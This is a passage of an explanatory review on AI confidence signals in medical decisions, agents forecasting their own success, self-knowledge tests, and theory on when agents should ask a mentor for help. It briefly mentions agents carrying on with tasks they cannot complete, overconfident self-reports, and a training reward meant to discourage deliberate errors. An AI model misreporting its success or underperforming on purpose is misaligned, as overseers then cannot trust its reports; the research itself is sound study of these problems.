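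Some learning-to-defer methods train the classifier and the referral rule together, as Sabbaghziarani and colleagues note. A model trained this way doesn't have to be good at everything. If radiologists almost never miss fractures but often miss small tumours, the training can concentrate on the tumours and leave difficult fractures to the radiologists. But the developers need records of what doctors decided on the same cases without help. Those records describe particular doctors at a particular time, so the rule can fail at a hospital with different staff even if the patients and scanners are the same.

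Using the system may also change how well doctors perform. The Decoder cites a 2025 Polish study of doctors who regularly used AI during colonoscopies. When they worked without it, their detection rate for precancerous growths fell from 28.4% to 22.4%. The study was observational, so other changes may have contributed. If AI use did cause the drop, a rule that hands cases to doctors based on their earlier performance would overestimate how well they do on those cases.

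### Whether the signal improves doctors' decisions

In many hospitals the doctor would see every case, with the model's answer and confidence as advice. The confidence signal then helps only if it leads the doctor to accept the right suggestions and reject the wrong ones. *Beyond Confidence Scores* (Gurney, Behzad and colleagues, 2026) discusses a controlled study with 272 participants that compared five ways of describing an AI system's performance. Telling people the system's overall accuracy did not improve their decisions. Showing them how it had performed on similar past cases improved them, especially when the system was confident but wrong.

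Suppose one case in five is rare, and an AI system is right on 90% of common cases and 40% of rare ones, which makes it right on 80% overall. A doctor working alone is right 70% of the time on both kinds. A doctor who knows only the overall figure does best to follow the system every time, and gets 80% right. A doctor who knows the separate figures can follow the system on common cases and ignore it on rare ones, and gets 0.8 × 90% + 0.2 × 70% = 86% right. The separate figures also show that the system is overconfident if it states 95% confidence on rare cases.

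*Beyond Predictions* (2025) describes a similar experiment, in which people made 40 predictions about individuals with help from an AI system. The system was 80% accurate and could also report its accuracy on similar individuals. People earned a bonus based on how many decisions they got right, but nobody's health was at stake. Gurney and colleagues present their findings as guidance for physicians, but they describe the 272 people in the study only as participants, so how well the result applies to medicine is uncertain.

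The participants made better decisions but didn't report understanding the system better. Gurney and colleagues take this as a sign that people learn when to rely on a system through experience with it rather than through explanations. Providing a record of similar cases requires somebody to define "similar" and know how the earlier cases turned out. A case unlike any earlier one would have no such record. Showing users that no record exists could be a useful warning, though the study's published summary doesn't report testing this.

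Earlier research on displaying a model's confidence has had mixed results. *Does Calibration Affect Human Actions?* (2025) reviews work in which showing confidence helped people trust the model to the right degree, but was not enough to improve the decisions that people and the model made together. In another study it reviews, overstating the model's confidence made people's final decisions more accurate, plausibly because they had been rejecting too much good advice. Overstating confidence would do harm if the model's advice were often wrong.

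AuntMinnie's *Model confidence, reader expertise affect reader-LLM collaboration* describes a study published in *Radiology* in August 2026. Jiyoung Song of Seoul National University Hospital and colleagues had ten readers diagnose 100 chest cases with help from a language model. In one arrangement, GPT-5 received radiologists' written descriptions of the images and was right on 76% of cases. In the other, the older GPT-4o received the images themselves and was right on 27%. Because the model and the input both changed, the difference doesn't show how much the descriptions helped.

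The odds of a successful interaction between reader and model, meaning the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, were 3.82 times as high with higher model confidence and 2.06 times as high with greater reader expertise (both figures are odds ratios). The association with confidence was weaker among experts. These results don't establish cause. A model that is right more often may also be more confident, so readers could have done better because the model was accurate, not because they used its confidence well.

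Better explanations of the diagnoses made readers less likely to reject a correct suggestion, but multiplied the odds that they would accept an incorrect one by 1.71. A reader who would otherwise accept half of the incorrect suggestions would then accept about 63%. Greater expertise multiplied the same odds by 0.54, which would lower the share from half to about 35%.

One patient had a fungal infection of the lungs called mucormycosis. Three of the five readers first chose a wrong diagnosis, but all five were right after seeing the model's correct suggestion and its excellent explanation. Another patient had a mass in the chest wall. The model wrongly suggested a cancer called synovial sarcoma and described the scan persuasively, and four of the five readers accepted the suggestion. A hospital that shows doctors a suggestion with every case depends on them to reject the wrong ones. If the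 model had declined to suggest a diagnosis, the readers would have had to rely on their own reading of the scan.

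## AI agents predicting their own success and behaviour

An *agent* is a language model that carries out a task in many steps, using tools such as a web browser or a code editor. It can do a lot of work or damage before anyone checks the result, so its user would like to know in advance whether it will succeed. Researchers have also asked whether a model can predict how it would behave in a given situation, and whether it can report what is happening inside its own network. These abilities are separate. For example, a model could predict its success just by recognising hard tasks, which requires no self-knowledge.

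### Estimates before, during and after a task

*Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026) tested three models on 100 programming tasks from SWE-bench Pro, which typically require changes to several files. One copy of each model did the task, and another copy estimated the probability of success. Before the work began, the second copy could read the task and the existing code. During the work it saw the steps so far, and afterwards it saw the finished code change but could not run tests.

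| Model | Actual success rate | Average estimate a quarter of the way through | Halfway | Three quarters | After the work |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 35% | 67% | 63% | 47% | 73% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 87% | 80% | 67% | 77% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 58% | 37% | 17% | 61% |

All three models were far too confident that their finished work had succeeded, and Gemini's estimates before starting averaged 99%. The estimates were also poor at separating successes from failures. When a random success was compared with a random failure, the estimate made after the work was higher for the success only 51% to 58% of the time, and guessing would give 50%. Estimates made before the work did slightly better, at 53% to 64%, but with 100 tasks the difference could be due to chance.

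If the difference is real, plausible code may mislead the model. For one task, the model estimated a 45% chance of success before the work began, because the task depended on the exact name of a browser setting that the agent couldn't look up. After seeing a code change that looked reasonable, it raised its estimate to 82%, but the change failed. Consulting other models wouldn't have helped much. Before the work began, all three models predicted the same outcome for 87% of tasks, and only 13% of those shared predictions were right.

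The agents' estimates of their chance of success fell as they worked, but by about as much on tasks that succeeded as on tasks that failed. This brought the average estimate closer to the actual success rate for GPT and Claude, but didn't help a user decide which runs to stop.

Telling the second copy to look for bugs, instead of asking it whether the code was correct, cut the calibration error from 42 to 30 percentage points for GPT and from 37 to 24 for Claude. It more than doubled the cost of each check, to $0.52. GPT's estimates fell equally for good and bad work, so a simple statistical correction of its original estimates worked better, cutting the error to 1 point. Claude's and Gemini's estimates fell more for bad work, which suggests that the search for bugs gave them useful information, but this too could be chance.

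Final estimates can be much better on other kinds of task. In *Last Step Matters*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2026) gave five open models difficult questions to answer by searching the web. The agents stated their confidence at every step. At the last step, their confidence was higher in a successful run than in a failed one for 85% of pairs on average. Halfway through, this was true for only about 60% of pairs, and neither token probabilities nor a combination of several measures did better.

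Li, Yu and colleagues attribute the weak early signal to agents changing direction during a run. On BrowseComp, a benchmark of hard-to-find facts, 87% of runs contained at least one such change. In one run, the agent was looking for a headmaster who had taught a future Nobel laureate and later became an ambassador. Its confidence fell from 70% to 55% over four searches. It then combined the clues, found the right man and finished with 95% confidence. The earlier low confidence reflected searches it later abandoned. The researchers therefore recommend letting the agent finish and restarting it if its final confidence is low, which worked better in their experiments than interrupting it.

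An agent's final confidence was more useful for web searches than for programming, perhaps because the agent can check an answer from the web against each clue in the question, whereas code may look right and still fail a test that the agent never sees. Neither study tested this explanation, and the two studies also used different models and different ways of asking for confidence.

The way researchers score these estimates can make an agent seem better at predicting its own success than it is. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026) tested a small Qwen2.5 model on household tasks in a simulated, text-based home. When the researchers pooled the confidence from every step of every run, it ranked steps from successful runs above steps from failed ones in about 79% of pairs. Before the first step, the figure was only 56%. If failed runs tend to last longer, confidence that declines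 with time will score well on the pooled measure. The study therefore compares each signal with a baseline that uses only the number of steps taken so far.

### Learning from failure

Experience makes some models more cautious, but it doesn't eliminate their overconfidence. In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) offered models nine programming contracts in a row. Each paid $1 for success and cost $1 for failure. The model could decline any contract, and it saw the result of each one it accepted. The researchers chose the contracts so that the model had a 50% chance of being able to complete each one. A model that accepted all of them would earn nothing on average, while one that knew exactly which it could complete would average 50 cents per contract offered.

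By the fifth contract, Claude Sonnet 3.5 was accepting only about half of the offers, and its profits rose. GPT-4.1 hardly changed its behaviour and earned roughly nothing. Even on the ninth contract, every model estimated its chance of success at above 50% on average, although about half of its earlier attempts had failed.

Profits rose mainly because the models declined more contracts, as they became only slightly better at telling which ones they could complete. Suppose a model identifies the more promising half of the contracts and succeeds on 65% of those. If it accepts only that half, it earns 0.5 × (0.65 − 0.35) = $0.15 per contract offered. If overconfidence leads it to accept everything, it earns nothing, even though it ranks the contracts equally well. Barkan and colleagues found that the models' decisions were roughly rational given their estimates, so the estimates were the main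 problem.

In another experiment, ten models estimated their chance of success after every tool call on 499 programming tasks. Claude Sonnet models became more confident as they worked, unlike the models in Kaddour and colleagues' study. The two studies used different models and tasks, and Kaddour and colleagues used a second copy of the model as an observer, whereas these agents judged their own work. Only four of the ten models were significantly better at telling successes from failures at the end than after the first step. Models that reason at length did no better than the others. The newest models tested were GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, so the results may not hold for later ones.

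There is some evidence of progress on the simpler question of whether a task is possible at all. *Do Agents Know What They Can't Do?* (2026) gave agents tasks they lacked the tools to complete. The agents often carried on anyway, particularly the open Qwen models. GPT-5.5 did so less often, although it did not have the highest success rate on the original tasks. Recognising an impossible task therefore seems to be partly separate from skill at completing tasks.

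Asking an agent about its uncertainty may also distract it slightly from its task. In *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026), the average success rate across five models and five benchmarks was 28.6% with the simplest method of asking and 27.0% with the most elaborate.

### How small errors add up

Long tasks are hard to forecast partly because small errors in reliability have large effects. If an agent has a 99% chance of getting each step right, the steps are independent, and any error ruins the task, its chance of completing 100 steps is

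0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 37%

An agent that put its reliability at 99.5% per step would predict a 61% chance of completing the whole task. If its true reliability were 99% per step, that prediction would be 24 percentage points too high.

An agent's steps are unlikely to be independent, because they share the same instructions, code and model. Suppose an agent does tasks of 100 steps each, making no errors on the easy half and getting 98% of steps right on the hard half. It averages 99% per step, but completes 100% of the easy tasks and 13% of the hard ones, or 57% overall. Errors also cluster when an agent misreads an instruction and builds on the mistake. For a given average error rate, more runs are free of errors when the errors cluster.

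The steps don't need to be independent if 99% is the chance of getting each step right given that every earlier step was right, because probabilities of that kind can always be multiplied. But the calculation still assumes that any error makes the task fail, and agents can often recover, as their changes of direction in web searches show. If an agent's errors were independent and it corrected half of them, its chance of completing 100 steps would be about 61% instead of 37%.

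Another problem with multiplying an agent's stated confidence in each step is that the product shrinks with every step, so it partly measures the run's length. *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* checked for this by replacing the stated values with random numbers, and with a score of 1 divided by the number of steps. Length had a noticeable effect in the shopping benchmark WebShop but a small one in another benchmark, REAL.

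### What the estimates are worth to a supervisor

An imperfect estimate can still help an organisation decide which work a person should check. In *READY or Not*, Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested 16 agents on 750 audits of patient records. In one audit, the agent had to determine whether a patient in intensive care had developed a kidney injury within 48 hours of a CT scan. The system accepted some of the agents' conclusions automatically and sent the rest to a clinician.

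Working alone, GPT-5.4 was right on 72.8% of audits and Claude Sonnet 5 on 72.5%. To qualify at a reliability target of 76%, GPT-5.4 needed human review of 39.2% of its cases, while Sonnet 5 needed only 29.6%. Sonnet 5 would therefore need 96 fewer reviews per thousand cases, a difference that ranking the agents by accuracy would not show.

Both figures are high. If GPT-5.4's confidence identified its errors perfectly and the clinician made no mistakes, reviewing 3.2% of cases would raise accuracy to 76%. With the same clinician, reviewing a random 12% would reach 76% on average. The two figures are higher than this partly because the test requires statistical evidence from new cases, and therefore a margin above the target.

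### Predicting one's own behaviour

Success depends on the task as well as the model, so a model's forecast of its own success tests its self-knowledge only indirectly. Binder and colleagues used a more direct test in *Looking Inward* (2024), asking models how they would behave. Barkan and colleagues cite the paper as a study of whether models can predict their own behaviour.

Researchers record how one model, A, responds to many prompts and train it to predict features of its own responses, such as whether it would choose the cautious option in a dilemma. They train a second model, B, on the same record, and then both models predict what A will do on new prompts. If A learned about itself only from the record, B should predict A's behaviour equally well. If A predicts better, that suggests it has *private access*, meaning information about itself that the record does not contain.

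Other explanations are possible. Model B may be less capable, or may process prompts so differently that it generalises wrongly from the record. Using a more capable B makes the test stricter. Model A might also work out its answer to the new prompt internally and then describe that answer. This would count as private access but would not require general knowledge of its own tendencies. It would also be of little use for a task of a hundred steps, which a model probably cannot run through internally before making its prediction.

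A model can also rate its own work differently from another model's without judging it more accurately. In Kaddour and colleagues' study, GPT's estimates were 23 percentage points higher for its own code than for code from another company's model, while Gemini's were 19 points higher for GPT's code than for its own. Both models were overconfident whether or not the code was their own.

*Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know* (Park, Meyerson and colleagues, 2026) describes an ongoing debate in which some researchers find no genuine self-knowledge in language models and others find that models have some access to their internal states.

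### Reporting internal states

A model's description of its own processing is hard to check, because the model has learned from human writing how people describe their thoughts. A convincing test needs evidence of the internal state that doesn't come from the model's report. For example, researchers could change the network's activations and see whether the report changes to match.

Kaddour and colleagues cite work by Lindsey, a researcher at Anthropic, as evidence that models have "limited but functional" awareness of their internal states. Such awareness would not automatically make a model good at forecasting. For example, whether a code change will pass its tests depends on the code and the tests, and a model might not learn about those even from a perfect view of its own activations.

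Park and colleagues studied whether a model can tell which facts it knows, which is a narrower kind of self-knowledge. They asked each question in two separate conversations. The model answered the question in one and said only whether it knew the answer in the other. How often the two agree is a misleading measure. Gemini 3 Flash answered 92.7% of the questions correctly, and its "yes" or "no" matched the result 90.7% of the time, but it would have matched 92.7% of the time by always saying "yes".

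The researchers therefore used a measure from psychology called d′:

d′ = Φ⁻¹(h) − Φ⁻¹(f)

h is the share of correctly answered questions for which the model replies "yes", f is the same share for wrongly answered questions, and Φ⁻¹ converts each share into a position on a bell curve. For Gemini, h is 97% and f is 88%, so d′ is 1.88 − 1.20 = 0.68. Replies that carried no information would score 0, and near-perfect replies would score 2.5 or more. The shares in the table were calculated from the published rates.

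| Model | Says it knows, when its answer is right | Says it knows, when its answer is wrong | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 95% | 77% | 0.94 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 97% | 88% | 0.68 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 84% | 53% | 0.95 |
| Qwen2.5 3B, before training | 23% | 15% | 0.29 |
| Qwen2.5 3B, after training | 71% | 31% | 1.02 |
| Gemma3 4B, before training | 20% | 19% | 0.04 |
| Gemma3 4B, after training | 69% | 33% | 0.92 |

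The training method makes many copies of a model, each with small random changes to its weights, and moves the model's weights towards those of the copies that score best. A copy earns one point for a right answer and one for correctly indicating whether it can answer the question. The point for a right answer discourages deliberate errors, as the accuracy term does in Damani and colleagues' training reward.

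Park and colleagues taught a model fictional facts and then trained its self-assessment on ordinary trivia, to check that it wasn't just recognising hard questions. It became better at telling which fictional facts it had learned, although the self-assessment training hadn't included them. The improvement carried over to other datasets and languages. But the questions were short and factual, so the results don't show whether similar training would help an agent forecast how it would do on a long task.

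### A theory of when to ask for help

An agent that can't forecast its success could instead ask for help whenever a situation is unfamiliar. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) shows when this is enough to avoid irreparable errors. Most learning theory assumes that an agent can try every action and recover from its mistakes. But if one untried action leads to permanent success and another to permanent disaster, the agent can't safely learn which is which by trial and error.

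In their setting, the agent faces a sequence of T situations. In each one it either acts or asks a mentor, who shows it what to do. Every action has some probability μ of avoiding catastrophe, given that none has happened yet, so the overall chance of avoiding it is

μ₁ × μ₂ × … × μ_T

The agent never sees these probabilities and learns only from the mentor. The goal is to avoid catastrophe almost as reliably as the mentor, while asking for help in a shrinking share of situations.

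The agent also needs some way to apply what it has learned to new situations. Plaut and colleagues assume *local generalisation*, which means that the mentor's action in one situation is nearly as safe in a similar one:

|μ(x, mentor's action for x) − μ(x, mentor's action for x′)| ≤ L × distance between x and x′

Suppose a mentor has shown the agent how to handle a 3 mm spot on an X-ray, and L is 0.02 per millimetre. Using the same action for a 3.1 mm spot then lowers the chance of avoiding catastrophe by at most 0.002.

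This assumption alone isn't enough. Plaut and colleagues prove that, in the worst case, an agent that asks for help in a shrinking share of situations is almost certain to cause a catastrophe if it runs for long enough, even if the mentor never would. In their proof, they divide the situations into many small sections and choose the safe action in each one independently, so asking for help in one section reveals nothing about the others. With 10,000 sections, L = 1 and situations spread evenly from 0 to 1, a wrong action lowers the chance of avoiding catastrophe by only 0.0025 percentage points on average. But an agent that guesses a million times makes about half a million wrong choices, which reduces its chance of avoiding catastrophe to roughly 1 in 270,000.

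The result changes if the mentor follows a rule from a known class that is simple enough to learn in ordinary settings, where mistakes are recoverable. The agent can then use a two-part algorithm. One part keeps a weight for each candidate rule, occasionally queries the mentor at random, and lowers the weights of rules that don't match the mentor's answers. The other part checks each action before the agent takes it, and asks for help if the mentor has not chosen that action in a sufficiently similar situation.

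The learning part limits the number of mistakes, and the similarity check limits the harm from each one to L times the distance threshold. For example, if each of 1,000 mistakes lowers the chance of avoiding catastrophe by at most 0.001 percentage points, together they lower it by at most 1 percentage point. With a suitable threshold, both the gap between agent and mentor and the share of situations in which the agent asks for help shrink towards zero as T grows.

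Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, extend the result to agents that must also earn rewards, and whose actions determine which situations they face next. The agent's total shortfall compared with the mentor, and its total number of requests, both grow no faster than roughly

T^((2n+1)/(2n+2))

where n is the number of dimensions needed to describe a situation. This grows more slowly than T, but only barely when n is large. The table divides it by T for a million steps, leaving out constants and smaller factors.

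| Dimensions | Main term of the limit on requests, as a share of steps |
|---|---|
| 1 | 3% |
| 2 | 10% |
| 10 | 53% |
| 100 | 93% |

These are worst-case limits, so an agent might ask the mentor much less often in practice. The researchers suggest that the limits could improve considerably if the agent started with existing data instead of learning everything from the mentor.

### What a real agent would need

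The theory assumes that the agent can measure exactly how similar two situations are, which Plaut and colleagues compare to having a perfect detector of unfamiliar inputs. The measure must also account for differences in danger. The command to delete a temporary file may differ by one word from the command to delete the only copy of a database. If the two commands are scored as similar, local generalisation fails, and the agent may go ahead when it should ask.

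The mentor must also be reliable and able to respond before the agent acts. A timely response can be impossible when many agents ask for help at once, as happened when Waymo's remote staff were overloaded.

Experiments suggest that existing detectors may not meet the theory's requirements. Plaut's *AI Safety via Generalization and Caution* describes tests with the video game CoinRun. During training, the coin was always at the far right of the level, and the agent learned to collect it about 95% of the time. When the researchers moved the coin, the agent ran past it to the right-hand wall. They then let the agent hand control to a mentor when a detector gave an alarm. An ensemble and another standard novelty detector did no better than asking for help at random.

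The two best methods were simple but only moderately successful. In the first, the agent asked for help when it gave a low probability to its preferred action. In the second, it asked with a fixed probability at every step, so it was more likely to ask in levels that took a long time. The second method worked only because running to the wall did no harm, and if the wrong goal had been dangerous, help might have come too late.

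An instruction alone can make language-model agents more cautious. Plaut reports a test of 12 models on 144 simulated tasks that involved using tools. The researchers told the agents to quit if they could not rule out negative consequences or needed more information. Another language model scored the results from 0 to 3. Safety rose by 0.40 points on average, while helpfulness fell by 0.03. The test doesn't show whether the option to quit caused the change or whether any reminder about safety would have worked.

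Liaw and Plaut (2026) studied an agent that has no mentor but has a safe fallback that earns nothing. Their algorithm tries the agent's normal behaviour only in situations close to its training, learns where that works, and uses the fallback everywhere else. Over time, the agent's average reward approaches the best possible. The proof assumes that situations are drawn independently from a fixed distribution and that rewards change gradually as situations become less familiar. A long task can break both assumptions, since each step depends on the last and a single unfamiliar detail can make a safe action dangerous.
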